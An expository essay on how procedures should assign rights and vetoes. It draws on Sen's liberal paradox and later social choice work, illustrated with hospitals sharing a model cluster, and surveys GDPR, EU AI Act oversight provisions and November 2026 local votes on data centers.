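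The permission rule lets either passenger force the same outcome, a smoke-free compartment. The smoker can choose not to smoke, and the non-smoker can refuse permission. The rule therefore works like the vetoes with a common default in the previous section, which never exclude every efficient option. This is an advantage, but it does little to show that the rule is fair to the smoker, who gets their last choice.

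### Who hands out the rights

The company decides which passengers may object and to what, and a designer decides this for the hospitals. Sen's theorem assumes that people already hold rights. Suzumura (2007) observes in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* that Sen never addressed how a society should confer them.

In *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation*, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996) proposed a two-stage framework for deciding what rights people have. Society first chooses a rights structure, meaning the actions open to each person and what results from them. People then act within it according to their preferences, and their actions produce an outcome. When choosing the structure, people rank combinations of an outcome and the structure that led to it.

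Suzumura uses a cake to explain why outcomes are not enough. A father can cut the cake into three equal pieces for three children, or let the children discuss how to divide it and then cut it themselves. If they decide on equal pieces, the outcome is the same, but only in the second case did the children take part in the decision. Patients might likewise accept a use of their records that they had helped to approve, but resent the same use if the hospital never asked them.

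People can agree on the rights and still reach an inefficient outcome. In another of Suzumura's examples, society can let C and D each choose a religion and whether to read a certain book, or it can choose one religion for both and let them decide only about the book. D thinks people should choose their own religion, and puts this above any outcome. C cares only about outcomes, but free choice would lead to the religions C prefers. Both therefore want the freer structure.

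Under the rights that C and D unanimously chose, each is free to decide whether to read the book. C reads it and D does not. But C cares more about D reading it than about reading it personally, and D cares more about C not reading it than about avoiding it personally. Both would therefore prefer that D read the book and C did not.

The choice of rights can also go wrong at the first stage. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2006), an earlier version of the train paper, considers people who compare outcomes under the same structure by their own tastes and, if two structures produce the same outcome, prefer the one that gives them more power. The paper requires the first-stage procedure to follow unanimous judgments and to compare any two combinations of outcome and structure only by how people rank those two. When people are self-interested in this way,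 every procedure that meets these requirements always chooses what one particular person would choose. If the chosen structure must also remain the best one however people's tastes in outcomes change, only structures that give this person complete control qualify.

The 2008 paper offers a solution that depends on people's attitudes. Suppose that everyone, with at most one exception, ranks any structure that leaves them powerless below the structures that give all the others some power, whatever the outcomes. Then a procedure without a dictator can choose a structure in which each person can exclude at least one option. For any preferences, this structure also has at least one outcome that is Pareto-efficient and stable, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own action. Other stable outcomes may still be dominated. Patients with this attitude would object to having no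 say over their records even when they are happy with what the hospital does with them. Patients who trust their doctors may not feel this way.

Choosing rights by a procedure also leads to a regress, because somebody has to choose that procedure and decide who takes part in it. As Lagerspetz notes, people cannot vote on who is entitled to vote unless somebody has already decided who votes on that question. Suzumura and Yoshihara's two-stage approach doesn't remove this difficulty, because it begins with a fixed list of people.

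In practice, the regress stops at an institution that already exists, such as a legislature, a hospital board or a city. Its boundaries were usually drawn before the problem arose and may fit it badly. Suzumura and Yoshihara point out that societies confer rights repeatedly, taking account of how earlier rights worked, so a poor initial list of who may object need not be permanent. But people left off the list will need a way to ask to be added.

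### What existing procedures grant

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view, and contest the decision.

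Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a program ranks the patients waiting for a kidney and a surgeon really weighs the ranking before choosing. The article may still apply when the human adds little. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

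Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including by ignoring or reversing an output or stopping the system. These powers go to whoever the organization using the system puts in charge, so a patient affected by a decision cannot use them. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that they believe harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it does not require the organization to change the decision. The article also excludes AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so a household that lost power because of such a system could not use it to find out why.

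The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The delay would last until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The proposed delay did not name Article 86, but it covered the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The package would also have reworded Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company can use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Anyone designing a procedure around these articles should check the current dates and wording first.

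Indigenous peoples have a claim to more than a right to object. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, states must consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands or resources. A data center that draws on a people's water could be such a project.

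People disagree about whether this amounts to a veto, largely because they read those four words differently. On one reading, the state must sincerely try to get consent but may go ahead if it fails. On the other, the state needs consent to go ahead, because asking is pointless if it can ignore the answer. The Declaration is firmer about forced removal, which it rules out without consent. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, took the middle position that indigenous peoples had no general veto, but that a significant, direct impact on their lives or territories created a strong presumption against proceeding without their consent.

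The Declaration is not a binding treaty, so the strength of its protection depends on national law and courts. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Suriname needed the Saramaka people's consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory. The right belongs to the people as a whole, so a member who disagrees with their representatives cannot block a project alone. Outsiders may also argue about who the representatives are.

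Proposed collective consent assemblies would apply a similar idea to data. Individual consent works badly when one person's data reveals something about others. For example, a patient who lets a model read their genetic record also reveals a good deal about their siblings, who haven't consented. An assembly drawn from the people the data describes could hear evidence, then accept or refuse a proposed use for the whole group. Forty randomly chosen patients might decide whether the hospitals' model may read any records at all. Their decision could bind patients who disagree, so the designer still has to choose whether individuals can opt out after the assembly accepts a use.

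The table compares these powers with those in American local votes on data centers.

| Procedure | Who may object | To what | What the objection does |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person whom the decision concerns | A significant decision made by software alone | Stops it, unless an exception applies; contract and consent exceptions allow human review |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer chosen by the organization using the system | An output of a high-risk system, or its operation | Stops or reverses it |
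| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | A harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output | Obtains an explanation |
| UN Declaration | An indigenous people, through its own institutions | A project affecting its lands or resources | Delays it for consultation; people dispute whether it can stop it |
| Consent assembly (proposed) | Members drawn from the people in the data | A proposed use of the data | Stops it, if the assembly has that power |
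| Local ban | Local voters | Data centers within the boundary | Stops them |
| Local moratorium | Local voters | New data centers | Delays them |
| Voter-approval rule | Local voters | Projects above a set size | Delays each one until a vote, which can stop it |
| Advisory question | Local voters | A project or policy | Informs officials only |

### The data-center votes of November 3, 2026

Press reports gave slightly different totals for the November 3 votes, but Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, has published a full breakdown. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, counts 41 local measures, and voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of them. The measures were in ten states: California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin.

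| Kind of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Passed |
| Rezoning that would allow data centers | 4 | Defeated |
| Data centers as an approved use of a site | 1 | Defeated |
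| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
| Extra review of large developments (Harwood) | 1 | Defeated |
| Non-binding opposition | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding support | 7 | Defeated |

Bonatesta labels nine of the measures non-binding. Voters limited data centers in 31 of the other 32. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) quotes Mother Jones as writing that everywhere except Harwood, voters had either banned data centers or halted all planned ones. This overstates the result. Nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, and 83% in Chouteau Township opposed approving data centers for AI, but both votes were advisory. The measure that passed in Perry, Ohio, only requires developers of very large centers to provide financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives.

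The wording of the questions doesn't seem to explain the pattern. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, reports 28 measures in which a yes vote would have limited or set conditions on data centers, and 13 in which it would have allowed or supported them. Voters approved 27 of the 28 and rejected all 13. If they had been voting against change, most of the restrictions would have failed.

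Some of the measures gave voters power over later decisions. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over half a million gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, adopted a similar rule for projects costing more than $450 million at one site. In Pattanaik and Suzumura's terms, these were first-stage votes, because residents chose who would make the later decisions.

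A ban can also take power away from later decision-makers. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that a campaigner in Monterey Park, California, was glad that future city councils cannot overturn the ban voters passed there in June. This protects residents from a council that developers have won over, but it also prevents a later council from accepting a much better offer on its own authority.

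Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception, but its residents voted on how the city approves large projects, not on whether to have a data center. The measure would have required an independent professional review, more public information, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by substantial evidence before the city approved a large project. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that residents rejected the measure 325 to 105. The city had already rezoned 320 acres for the company Applied Digital in 2025, and the measure would not have affected that project.

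Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, said that it also covered other businesses and would have cost too much for a city of Harwood's size. Mike Swartz, who supported it, said that the speed of the existing project had blindsided residents. Harwood rejected a right to be heard, which is much weaker than the bans that passed elsewhere. The vote may reflect concerns about paperwork as much as views on data centers.

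### Who could vote, and who else was affected

Voters who lived within the boundary each had one vote, but somebody first had to put the question on the ballot. Montminy cites a September count in which citizens had petitioned for 31 of 38 measures and local governments had referred the other seven. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) reports that opponents in Wilmington, Ohio, needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning of land for a $6 billion data center. That was 35% of the number who had voted in the last election for governor. To force a vote, a single household next to the site would have had to persuade more than a thousand other people to sign.

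Officials can also change the question put to voters. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium that originally covered data centers of at least 25,000 square feet. McCauley notes that the town's select board lowered the threshold to 2,500 on November 4. Goodin thought affected people should share this power over the agenda.

A data center affects people outside the town where it is built. Miller's roundup includes a report that developers of the Joliet center are refusing to make $587 million in advance payments to the electricity company ComEd. The payments are meant to keep the project's costs from reaching ComEd's other customers, many of whom live outside Joliet and had no vote there. People elsewhere who might use the center's computing power had no vote either. In Granite City, Illinois, some commenters supported a proposed data center because of union jobs, and some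 workers on such a site might live outside the township that votes on it.

A local vote leaves out some affected people and includes others with little at stake. It may still be a reasonable compromise, since noise and traffic mostly affect people nearby. The case for a local vote is weaker for electricity costs, which a utility can spread over a whole region.

### Could many local vetoes leave every town worse off?

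They could, if each data center brings benefits to other towns. Suppose each of three towns can accept or refuse one center. Each center brings a benefit of 2 to all three towns, perhaps through cheaper services, but does its host 5 in harm through noise and lost land. Each town's net gain depends on how many towns accept.

| Centers built | Net gain to each host | Net gain to each other town |
|---|---|---|
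| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | – |

Each town is better off by 3 if it refuses, whatever the others do. All three therefore use their vetoes and get nothing, although each would gain 1 if all three accepted. But if each center were worth only 1 to each town, each town would lose 2 if all three accepted, and refusing would be the right choice.

Local control can also allow too much building. Suppose three towns share a river, and each can host a data center. A center brings its host 4 in tax revenue, but the water it takes reduces each town's welfare by 2. Each town gains 2 by accepting, whatever the others do. If all three accept, each collects 4, loses 6 and ends up 2 worse off than if none had accepted.

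The November results cannot show which of these cases is closer to the truth, because voters were asked only about their own area. They did not say whether they would accept a center if other towns did too, or whether they would rather have one in the next county than none. After the Monterey Park vote, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the ban signaled that the area was closed for business. Even if the ban deters investment, this does not show that residents lose more than they gain, let alone that every town does. Payments to the host town could also change what each town gains or loses, so the outcome would depend on how the towns bargain.

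A larger electorate would include more of the people affected, but it could overrule the town that has to live with the result. Montminy describes a proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution that would ban data centers above 25 megawatts statewide. Its backers failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July 1 and are now aiming for November 2027. If it passed, a town could not have a data center that large even if all its residents wanted one.

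## Decide how a protection works and whether its holder can give it up

A procedure must specify what an objection does, as well as who may object and to what. Hospital A's right over its own records could be a rule about outcomes. If A prefers an idle machine to a run on its records, the procedure must then rank the idle machine higher. The right could instead be a permission for A to switch the model off, in which case the outcome depends on whether A does so and on what everyone else does.

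Sen's theorem treats rights as rules about outcomes. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that this misdescribes rights, and Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden and others worked out the alternative, in which a right is a set of permitted actions. Sugden's *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) argues that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty and that Sen's 1983 defense of it fails.

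### Rights as rankings and rights as actions

In *Individual Rights Revisited*, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) used a counterexample to argue that Sen's version often conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by a right. In the example, which Pattanaik and Xu (2006) retell in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt, and each may choose which to wear.

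| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Both white | 1 white, 2 blue |
| Second choice | Both blue | 1 blue, 2 white |
| Third choice | 1 white, 2 blue | Both white |
| Fourth choice | 1 blue, 2 white | Both blue |

Neither person knows what the other wants, and both are cautious, so each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad. For both, that is the white shirt, which at worst gives them their third choice, so they both wear white. Person 2 would rather have worn blue while person 1 wore white, so if person 2 is decisive between those two outcomes in Sen's sense, the result violates person 2's right. Yet person 2 chose white freely, and nobody interfered.

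If both people were optimists instead, each would pick the shirt that could lead to the result they like most, and person 2 would wear blue. The outcome would change even though nobody's preferences had. A rule that assigns a result to each profile of preferences can't describe this, because the result also depends on how people act when they are unsure.

Pattanaik and Xu attribute the problem to Sen's requirement that the holder's preference prevail whatever other options are available. If person 1 owned only a white shirt, and person 2 knew it, person 2 would pick the better of two outcomes, and the two ideas of a right would coincide. They differ when the holder has to guess. A hospital that guesses wrong about its neighbor may be unlucky, but it hasn't lost a right just because it regrets its decision.

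### Writing down who can guarantee what

*Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) uses the example of the two shirts to define the tools for describing rights as actions. The game form has two actions for each person and an outcome for each of the four combinations. Adding preferences turns the game form into a game, which is necessary for predicting what people will do.

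An *effectivity function* keeps less information. For each coalition, it lists the sets of outcomes that the coalition can guarantee. A coalition can guarantee a set if its members have some combination of actions that puts the outcome in that set whatever everyone else does. Person 1 can guarantee that the outcome is either "both white" or "1 white, 2 blue" by wearing white. Together, the two can guarantee any single outcome, but neither can guarantee alone that the shirts match.

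That last fact depends on timing. If person 2 sees person 1's shirt before choosing, person 2 can guarantee either a match or a mismatch. The rule still lets each person choose their own shirt, but moving second gives person 2 a new power. Similarly, a designer who lets one hospital wait for the other's decision gives the waiting hospital extra power, and can avoid this by collecting both decisions at once.

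Peleg also proves when a game form can deliver a given list of guarantees, assuming that everyone together can bring about any outcome. A coalition that can guarantee a set of outcomes must also be able to guarantee any set that contains it. If two coalitions with no shared members can each guarantee a set of outcomes, then together they must be able to guarantee the overlap of their sets, which therefore can't be empty.

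This gives a quick way to check promises about the single shared cluster. Suppose the designer promises hospitals A and B that each can always get a run on its own records. No outcome satisfies both guarantees, so no set of permitted actions can deliver both. Suppose instead that each hospital can guarantee only that the model won't read its own records. An idle cluster satisfies both guarantees, and a procedure can honor them both.

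### Protecting the choice from retaliation

A permission is worth little if someone else can punish its use. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of a worker who may practice any religion and an employer who may dismiss workers. A list of permitted physical actions would have to include dismissal, so it would leave the employer free to fire the worker for being a Muslim.

Pattanaik and Xu suggest listing permitted strategies instead. If the worker can be a Hindu or a Muslim, the employer has four possible plans: keep the worker either way, dismiss the worker either way, dismiss only a Hindu, or dismiss only a Muslim. The worker's right rules out the last two. Similarly, a health authority could be free to fund hospital A or not, but not to make the funding depend on whether A runs the model. Pattanaik and Xu concede that this approach brings in motives indirectly, since applying the rule means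 inferring the employer's motive from what the employer would have done if the worker had chosen differently.

Pattanaik and Xu's other example concerns a law that lets women go out unescorted, and a husband who intends to punish his wife if she does. The wife stays home. If she would have stayed home anyway, they see a potential violation of her right but not an actual one. If she stays home because she fears the punishment, they hold that he has violated her right. No punishment occurs in either case, so counting punishments would not reveal the violation. Likewise, every hospital may run the model because it fears a funding cut, even if the health authority has never cut anyone's funding.

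### Two free choices, one poor result

Treating rights as actions at least ensures an outcome, whereas in Sen's framework the procedure may have no acceptable choice. If each hospital has its own machine and decides alone whether to run the model, their choices always produce an outcome, even in Gibbard's case, where one hospital wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

The outcome can still be one that they would both exchange for another. The case of the two machines, where hospital A is cautious and B would most like both hospitals to run the model, looks like this as a game:

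| | B does not run it | B runs it |
|---|---|---|
| A does not run it | No runs: A's first choice, B's fourth | B only: third choice of both |
| A runs it | A only: second choice of both | Both run it: A's fourth choice, B's first |

As before, A keeps its machine off and B runs the model, although both would prefer that only A run it. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party has a choice that is best for it whatever the other does, but those choices together produce a result that both like less than another possible one.

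Gibbard's version of the case was about the color of bedroom walls, where white corresponds to an idle machine and yellow to a run. The example doesn't depend on anything specific to hospitals or models.

The critics of Sen's version of rights mostly accepted this. In the opening of their article, which Suzumura reprints, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura say they expect the conflict with efficiency to persist under virtually every plausible concept of rights. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, identify properties of a game form that produce this conflict, under several assumptions about how people play. Smaller powers can avoid the conflict: the structures that Suzumura and Yoshihara recommend, which let each person exclude at least one option, always have some stable and efficient outcome. But a hospital has a larger power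 than that if it controls its own machine whatever its neighbor does.

Sen replied to the game-form critics in 1992. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, quote his central point: "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'." Somebody has to decide which actions each person may take, and Sen held that asking how they decide makes the link between the two models clear. Hospital A may switch off its own machine but not B's, presumably because of what each action would do to the two hospitals, and judging that means comparing outcomes. Sen's reply seems right about how designers choose permissions, but it doesn't answer the shirt example, in which the decisive person chose freely and still got a disliked outcome.

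Gotoh and colleagues also quote the economist Michael Farrell, who thought in 1976 that a liberal would refuse to rank private matters. Farrell proposed grouping together all outcomes that differ only in private matters. Society chooses a group, and individuals' private choices determine which outcome in that group occurs. If running the model is each hospital's private business, all four outcomes fall into one group, society has nothing to choose, and the hospitals' own choices lead to the model running only at B. Farrell admitted that people would have political disputes over where to draw the groups.

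### Letting holders trade their rights

Both hospitals would gain from a deal in which A runs the model and B leaves its machine off. The economist Peter Bernholz argued in 1974 that people could exchange rights in this way, and Gibbard built a version of the idea into a rule the same year.

Under Gibbard's rule, your right to reject one outcome in favor of another lapses if using it would let other people use their own rights or follow a unanimous preference to bring about a different outcome that you like no better than the one you rejected.

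Suppose the hospitals are considering a run at A only.

1. Hospital A would rather have no runs, and has a right to switch its machine off. But B would then switch its own machine on. A would end up with a run at B only, which it likes less than a run at A only, so A's right lapses.
2. Hospital B would rather have runs at both, and has a right to switch its machine on. But A would then switch its own machine off, which again leads to a run at B only. B's right lapses too.
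3. A's right still excludes runs at both, and B's right still excludes no runs, because these are the worst outcomes for their respective holders and using the right can't make things worse.
4. Both hospitals prefer a run at A only to a run at B only. That leaves a run at A only as the choice.

Gibbard proved that a procedure can respect rights of this kind and the Pareto principle at every profile. But his solution has a strange result. In the bedroom-wall version, each person gets a color they would dislike no matter which color the other person had, which Suzumura found hard to accept. In the hospital example, the cautious hospital runs the model and the keen one goes without.

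The rule also treats a right as waived without the holder's consent if the holders' rankings imply that using it would be unwise. A hospital might know this and still want to refuse the waiver. To make the same calculation itself, a hospital would have to know everyone else's rights and preferences.

The rule's exact wording matters a great deal. Jerry Kelly, another social choice theorist, suggested in 1976 that a right should lapse only if using it would leave the holder strictly worse off. Suzumura proved in 1980 that, with this change, no procedure can honor rights at every profile, even without the Pareto principle. In the earlier example, two hospitals choose between an old and a new version of the model, and A wants to match while B wants to differ. Suppose A also regards the two mismatches as equally bad, and B regards the two matches as equally bad. If A moves to match B, B can move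 away again, which leaves A exactly as well off as before. A's right therefore lapses under Gibbard's wording but stands under Kelly's. The same is true of every other right in the example, so Kelly's version brings back the whole cycle and excludes all four outcomes.

Actual contracts avoid this calculation because the parties decide for themselves what to give up, but somebody has to enforce them. Once the hospitals have signed, A would gain by quietly switching its machine off, and B by switching its own on. In Crooked Timber's discussion of Sen's book example, if the less prudish man breaks the deal by reading the book, the state orders him to pay the prude a penalty and eventually imprisons him if he won't pay.

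Sen objected that such enforcement would intrude on the private life the rights were meant to protect. Someone would have to check that the prude was reading the book and not just turning the pages. The objection is weaker for machines, since a log can show whether a model ran. But hospital A could run the model and ignore its output, and detecting that would require a much closer look at how A's doctors work.

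Sen also objected that the holders may not want such a contract, even if they would prefer its result. Hospital A ranks a run on its own records above a run on B's, but it may think it wrong to trade its own patients' data for B's restraint. A ranking of outcomes doesn't record this, so a procedure that uses only rankings can't distinguish a bargain A missed from one it would refuse.

The hospitals might manage without enforcement if they could predict each other's policies. Suzumura examines this possibility using Nigel Howard's theory of metagames, in which people choose policies for responding to each other instead of single actions. Suppose hospital A adopts the policy of running the model only if B's machine stays off. B keeps its machine off if A has that policy, and otherwise switches it on. Neither hospital then gains by acting differently. If A changed its policy, B would run the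 model, and the best outcome A could get is the model running only at B. If B switched its machine on, A would switch its own off, and the model would again run only at B.

This makes a run only at A stable. But a run only at B is also stable in the same analysis, so the hospitals may still end up with that outcome. When one hospital wants to match and the other wants to differ, no outcome is stable for both under this approach.

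### Leaving some preferences out of the unanimity test

A procedure could also keep everyone's rights but count fewer of their preferences about other people's affairs. Sen proposed this in 1976, and Suzumura extended it in 1978. The idea depends on someone being a *liberal*, which here means a person who wants their own preferences to count only where they fit with other people's preferences about those people's own protected matters.

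In the original case of the single shared cluster, the two hospitals' rights together rank running the model on B's records above leaving the cluster idle, and leaving it idle above running the model on A's records. Both hospitals prefer A's records to B's, which contradicts this ranking. If A is a liberal, it asks the procedure to disregard its own preference for A's records over B's. The agreement is then no longer unanimous, the cycle disappears, and the cluster runs the model on B's records. The result would be the same if B were the liberal instead, because either hospital alone can break unanimity.

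The method works only if the protected preferences fit into one ranking, so it fails if rights conflict with one another. For people who each control their own walls or machines, Suzumura avoids such conflicts by protecting only unconditional preferences, such as hospital A's preference to keep its machine idle whatever B does. With two machines, only B's machine then runs.

That is the dominated outcome, so the conflict with efficiency remains, but the hospitals' shared preference for a run at A only no longer counts as a reason to overrule them. This is easier to accept for bedroom walls than for a clinical model. It may also leave the liberal worse off. With the single cluster, A's restraint leads to a run on B's records, which A ranks last.

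Critics ask who decides which preferences to leave out. Suzumura describes two possibilities. An "active" liberal works out which preferences to withdraw and needs a lot of information about other people's rights and wishes to do so. A "passive" liberal leaves the decision to a well-informed umpire.

The umpire can largely determine the outcome by choosing which ranking to use. In the earlier case, each hospital has a right over the redaction of its own records, and the cluster will run the model on one hospital's records, either redacted or full. Suzumura analyzes a problem with these preferences. Thirteen complete rankings, including those with ties, are consistent with the two protected preferences. If A is the liberal, one of these rankings leads to the choice of A's redacted records. If B is the liberal, another leads to B's full records. If both are liberals, a third makes those two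 options tie.

If nobody volunteers to be a liberal, someone has to judge people's reasons for their rankings, and they can't tell from the rankings alone whether hospital B is meddling or is worried about patients it shares with hospital A.

### Letting rights give way

Another approach lets a right yield when it prevents an outcome everyone prefers. It is hard to decide which right should yield, and to what, even though the approach seems harmless because "everyone" includes the right's holder.

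A designer might first remove every dominated option, then apply the rights to whatever remains. With two machines, the first step removes a run at B only, because a run at A only dominates it. But each hospital's right then excludes a run at A only, because A would rather have no runs and B would rather have runs at both. The outcomes left are no runs and runs at both, each of which is one hospital's first choice and the other's last.

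The designer could instead suspend both rights and choose a run at A only. Hospital A would then have to run a model it would switch off if it could. A agreed that this was better than a run at B only, but that does not mean it consented to the run.

Some theorists have proposed that rights should yield for reasons other than unanimity. Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative externalities and Sen's liberalism theorem*, consider making a person decisive only if their choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" (serious harm) on others. They interpret Sen's cycles as a sign that people's choices are creating difficulties for each other. This fits the shared cluster fairly well. If A insists on an idle cluster over a run on A's records, B gets its last choice instead of its first. The same happens to A if B insists on a run on B's records over an idle cluster.

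Suzumura's 1978 proposal gives you the right to decide between two options unless the one you reject is more just, meaning that its worst-off person is better off. Suzumura proved that a procedure can respect these limited rights and the Pareto principle at every profile. The proof requires comparisons between people's welfare, which Sen's framework doesn't use.

In the redaction case, such a test can leave A with no protection. Suppose B is a poor hospital whose patients are worse off in every outcome than A's. The just ranking is then B's, which puts A's full records first. A has a right to redact its records, but the test overrides that right because redaction is worse for B. Unanimous preferences and B's own right exclude the remaining options, so the model reads A's records in full. A's patients may well feel that the right did not protect them in the one case where they needed it.

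### A right that its holder can sign away

Even if a holder freely agrees in writing to give up a right, the designer still has to decide whether the agreement should bind. A right is *alienable* if its holder can give it up or transfer it, and *inalienable* if the holder keeps it whatever they sign. The American Declaration of Independence describes life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness as inalienable rights.

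*The representation of alienable and inalienable rights* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2009) illustrates the difference with a mine owner who hires only workers who attend a certain church. The example is loosely based on the economist Friedrich Hayek's discussion of coercion in a mining town. The worker is initially unemployed and does not attend the church. Starting or ending employment requires both parties' consent, but an unemployed worker decides alone whether to attend.

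They then compare two versions of the law. If freedom of worship is alienable, the employment contract specifies whether the worker attends church, and later changes need both parties' consent. If it is inalienable, the worker can start or stop attending at any time, employed or not.

| | Worker | Mine owner |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Job, no church | Job, church |
| Second choice | Job, church | No job, church |
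| Third choice | No job, no church | No job, no church |
| Fourth choice | No job, church | Job, no church |

If the right is alienable, the worker probably takes the job and goes to church. If it is inalienable, the worker can't make a binding promise to attend and would stop as soon as the contract was signed. The mine owner foresees this and doesn't hire. The worker stays unemployed and doesn't attend church, although both worker and owner would have preferred the job with church.

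This undoes an optimistic result of Gärdenfors, who argued in 1981 that rational people would always reach an efficient outcome if everyone acting together could bring about any outcome. McQuillin and Sugden point out that the argument assumes people remain bound by their agreements. The purpose of an inalienable right is to let people act on their own even after they have joined an agreement.

The inefficiency also depends on the rule about dismissal. If the mine owner could end the contract alone, they could hire the worker and threaten dismissal for missing church, and the inalienable right would protect very little. Pattanaik and Xu want to prohibit this retaliation. Prohibiting it protects the worker's worship but also gives the mine owner a reason not to hire. It is hard to ban the threat while still allowing the owner to offer a job in return for churchgoing, because both are plans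 that depend on the worker's private choice.

### Why a list of guarantees misses the difference

Both versions of the law have the same effectivity function. At the start, the worker can guarantee staying unemployed, with or without church. The mine owner can guarantee that the worker stays unemployed. Together they can bring about any of the four outcomes. The laws differ only in what the worker can do once employed, and the worker can't become employed without the mine owner.

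McQuillin and Sugden therefore propose listing, for each situation, which coalitions can move from it to which other situations. They call this list a *transition function*.

| Change | Alienable right | Inalienable right |
|---|---|---|
| Start or stop church while unemployed | Worker alone | Worker alone |
| Start or end the job | Both together | Both together |
| Start or stop church while employed | Both together | Worker alone |

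To test whether a right is inalienable, the designer checks that the holder has the guarantee in every situation the parties could reach, not only at the start.

Their other examples have the same structure. When John Stuart Mill wrote *The Subjection of Women* in 1869, a single English woman could choose how to invest her inheritance, but if she married, her husband made that choice. Mill wanted wives to keep control of their property. The effectivity function is again the same before and after Mill's reform, because the woman can always protect her inheritance by staying single.

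Resale rules can let the first owner of a good keep a veto over every later sale, or they can pass the veto to the buyer along with the good. An owner who wants to keep the good from a particular person can safely sell under the first rule, but must refuse to sell at all under the second. The same problem arises if hospital A lets B's model read its patient records and B wants to pass them on to a university. Unless A's veto survives the transfer, A can be sure of protecting the records only by never sharing them.

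A hospital could face the same choice as the mine worker. Suppose a regional network offers hospital A cheap computing time if A agrees to run the network's model. The network may not make the offer if A can withdraw at any moment, but without a right to withdraw, A could have to keep running a model that turns out to harm patients.

### Before making a protection waivable

A designer who wants to allow waivers should first be able to answer some practical questions.

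1. **Whose protection is it?** Hospital A can give up its own control over its machine. If the right protects the patients whose records the model reads, A's signature is not enough.
2. **Did the holder actually decide?** Gibbard's rule infers waivers from rankings. A hospital that ranks a run at A only above a run at B only has not said that it will run the model.
3. **What does refusing cost?** *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007), which looks for general rules on when to override free contracts, observes that the principle of free contract presumes some account of what is voluntary. A worker in a town with a single mine has fewer alternatives than one who can apply elsewhere. The designer should ask what the holder would have had if nobody had been allowed to request the waiver.
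4. **What if everyone asks for it?** If one mine in ten hires only churchgoers, other workers can go to the remaining nine. If all ten do, keeping the right means having no job. A waiver that looks acceptable in a single contract may be a bad standard term.
5. **What can the holder still do alone afterwards?** There are useful positions between a permanent waiver and one that the holder can cancel at will. Hospital A could promise to run the model for six months, with a right to stop at once if it finds evidence of harm. The network would get some security, and A would keep the part of the right that matters most to its patients.
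6. **Can anyone check compliance without doing the harm that the right prevents?** Reading a machine's log is probably acceptable. Watching how doctors use the output may not be.
7. **Does the waiver cost the holder anything?** Sometimes it doesn't, as when a hospital's priority for a block of computing time blocks a swap between two others without getting the hospital a better block itself.

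## Share out computing time and other goods when parties hold guarantees or priorities

Some procedures for dividing goods can use thousands of waivers that leave their holders no worse off. Whether they can depends on whether the designer has promised guarantees or priorities. A *guarantee* entitles a party to a minimum amount, such as half of a cluster's capacity, but not to particular machines or hours. A *priority* applies to a specific item, such as the slot from midnight to six.

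If guarantees are compatible with each other, a designer can always honor them and still choose an efficient outcome. Honoring priorities can rule out every efficient outcome, even when each party cares only about what it gets. Sen's conflict arose because the hospitals cared about each other's records. Suppose they now care only about their own computing time.

### Why guarantees leave room for efficiency

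Suppose each of two hospitals has a guarantee worth half the cluster. These guarantees work like vetoes whose common default is an equal split, so some efficient division always gives both hospitals at least what the designer promised them. This holds even though capacity is divisible and there are infinitely many divisions, because the hospitals can use the cluster's full capacity.

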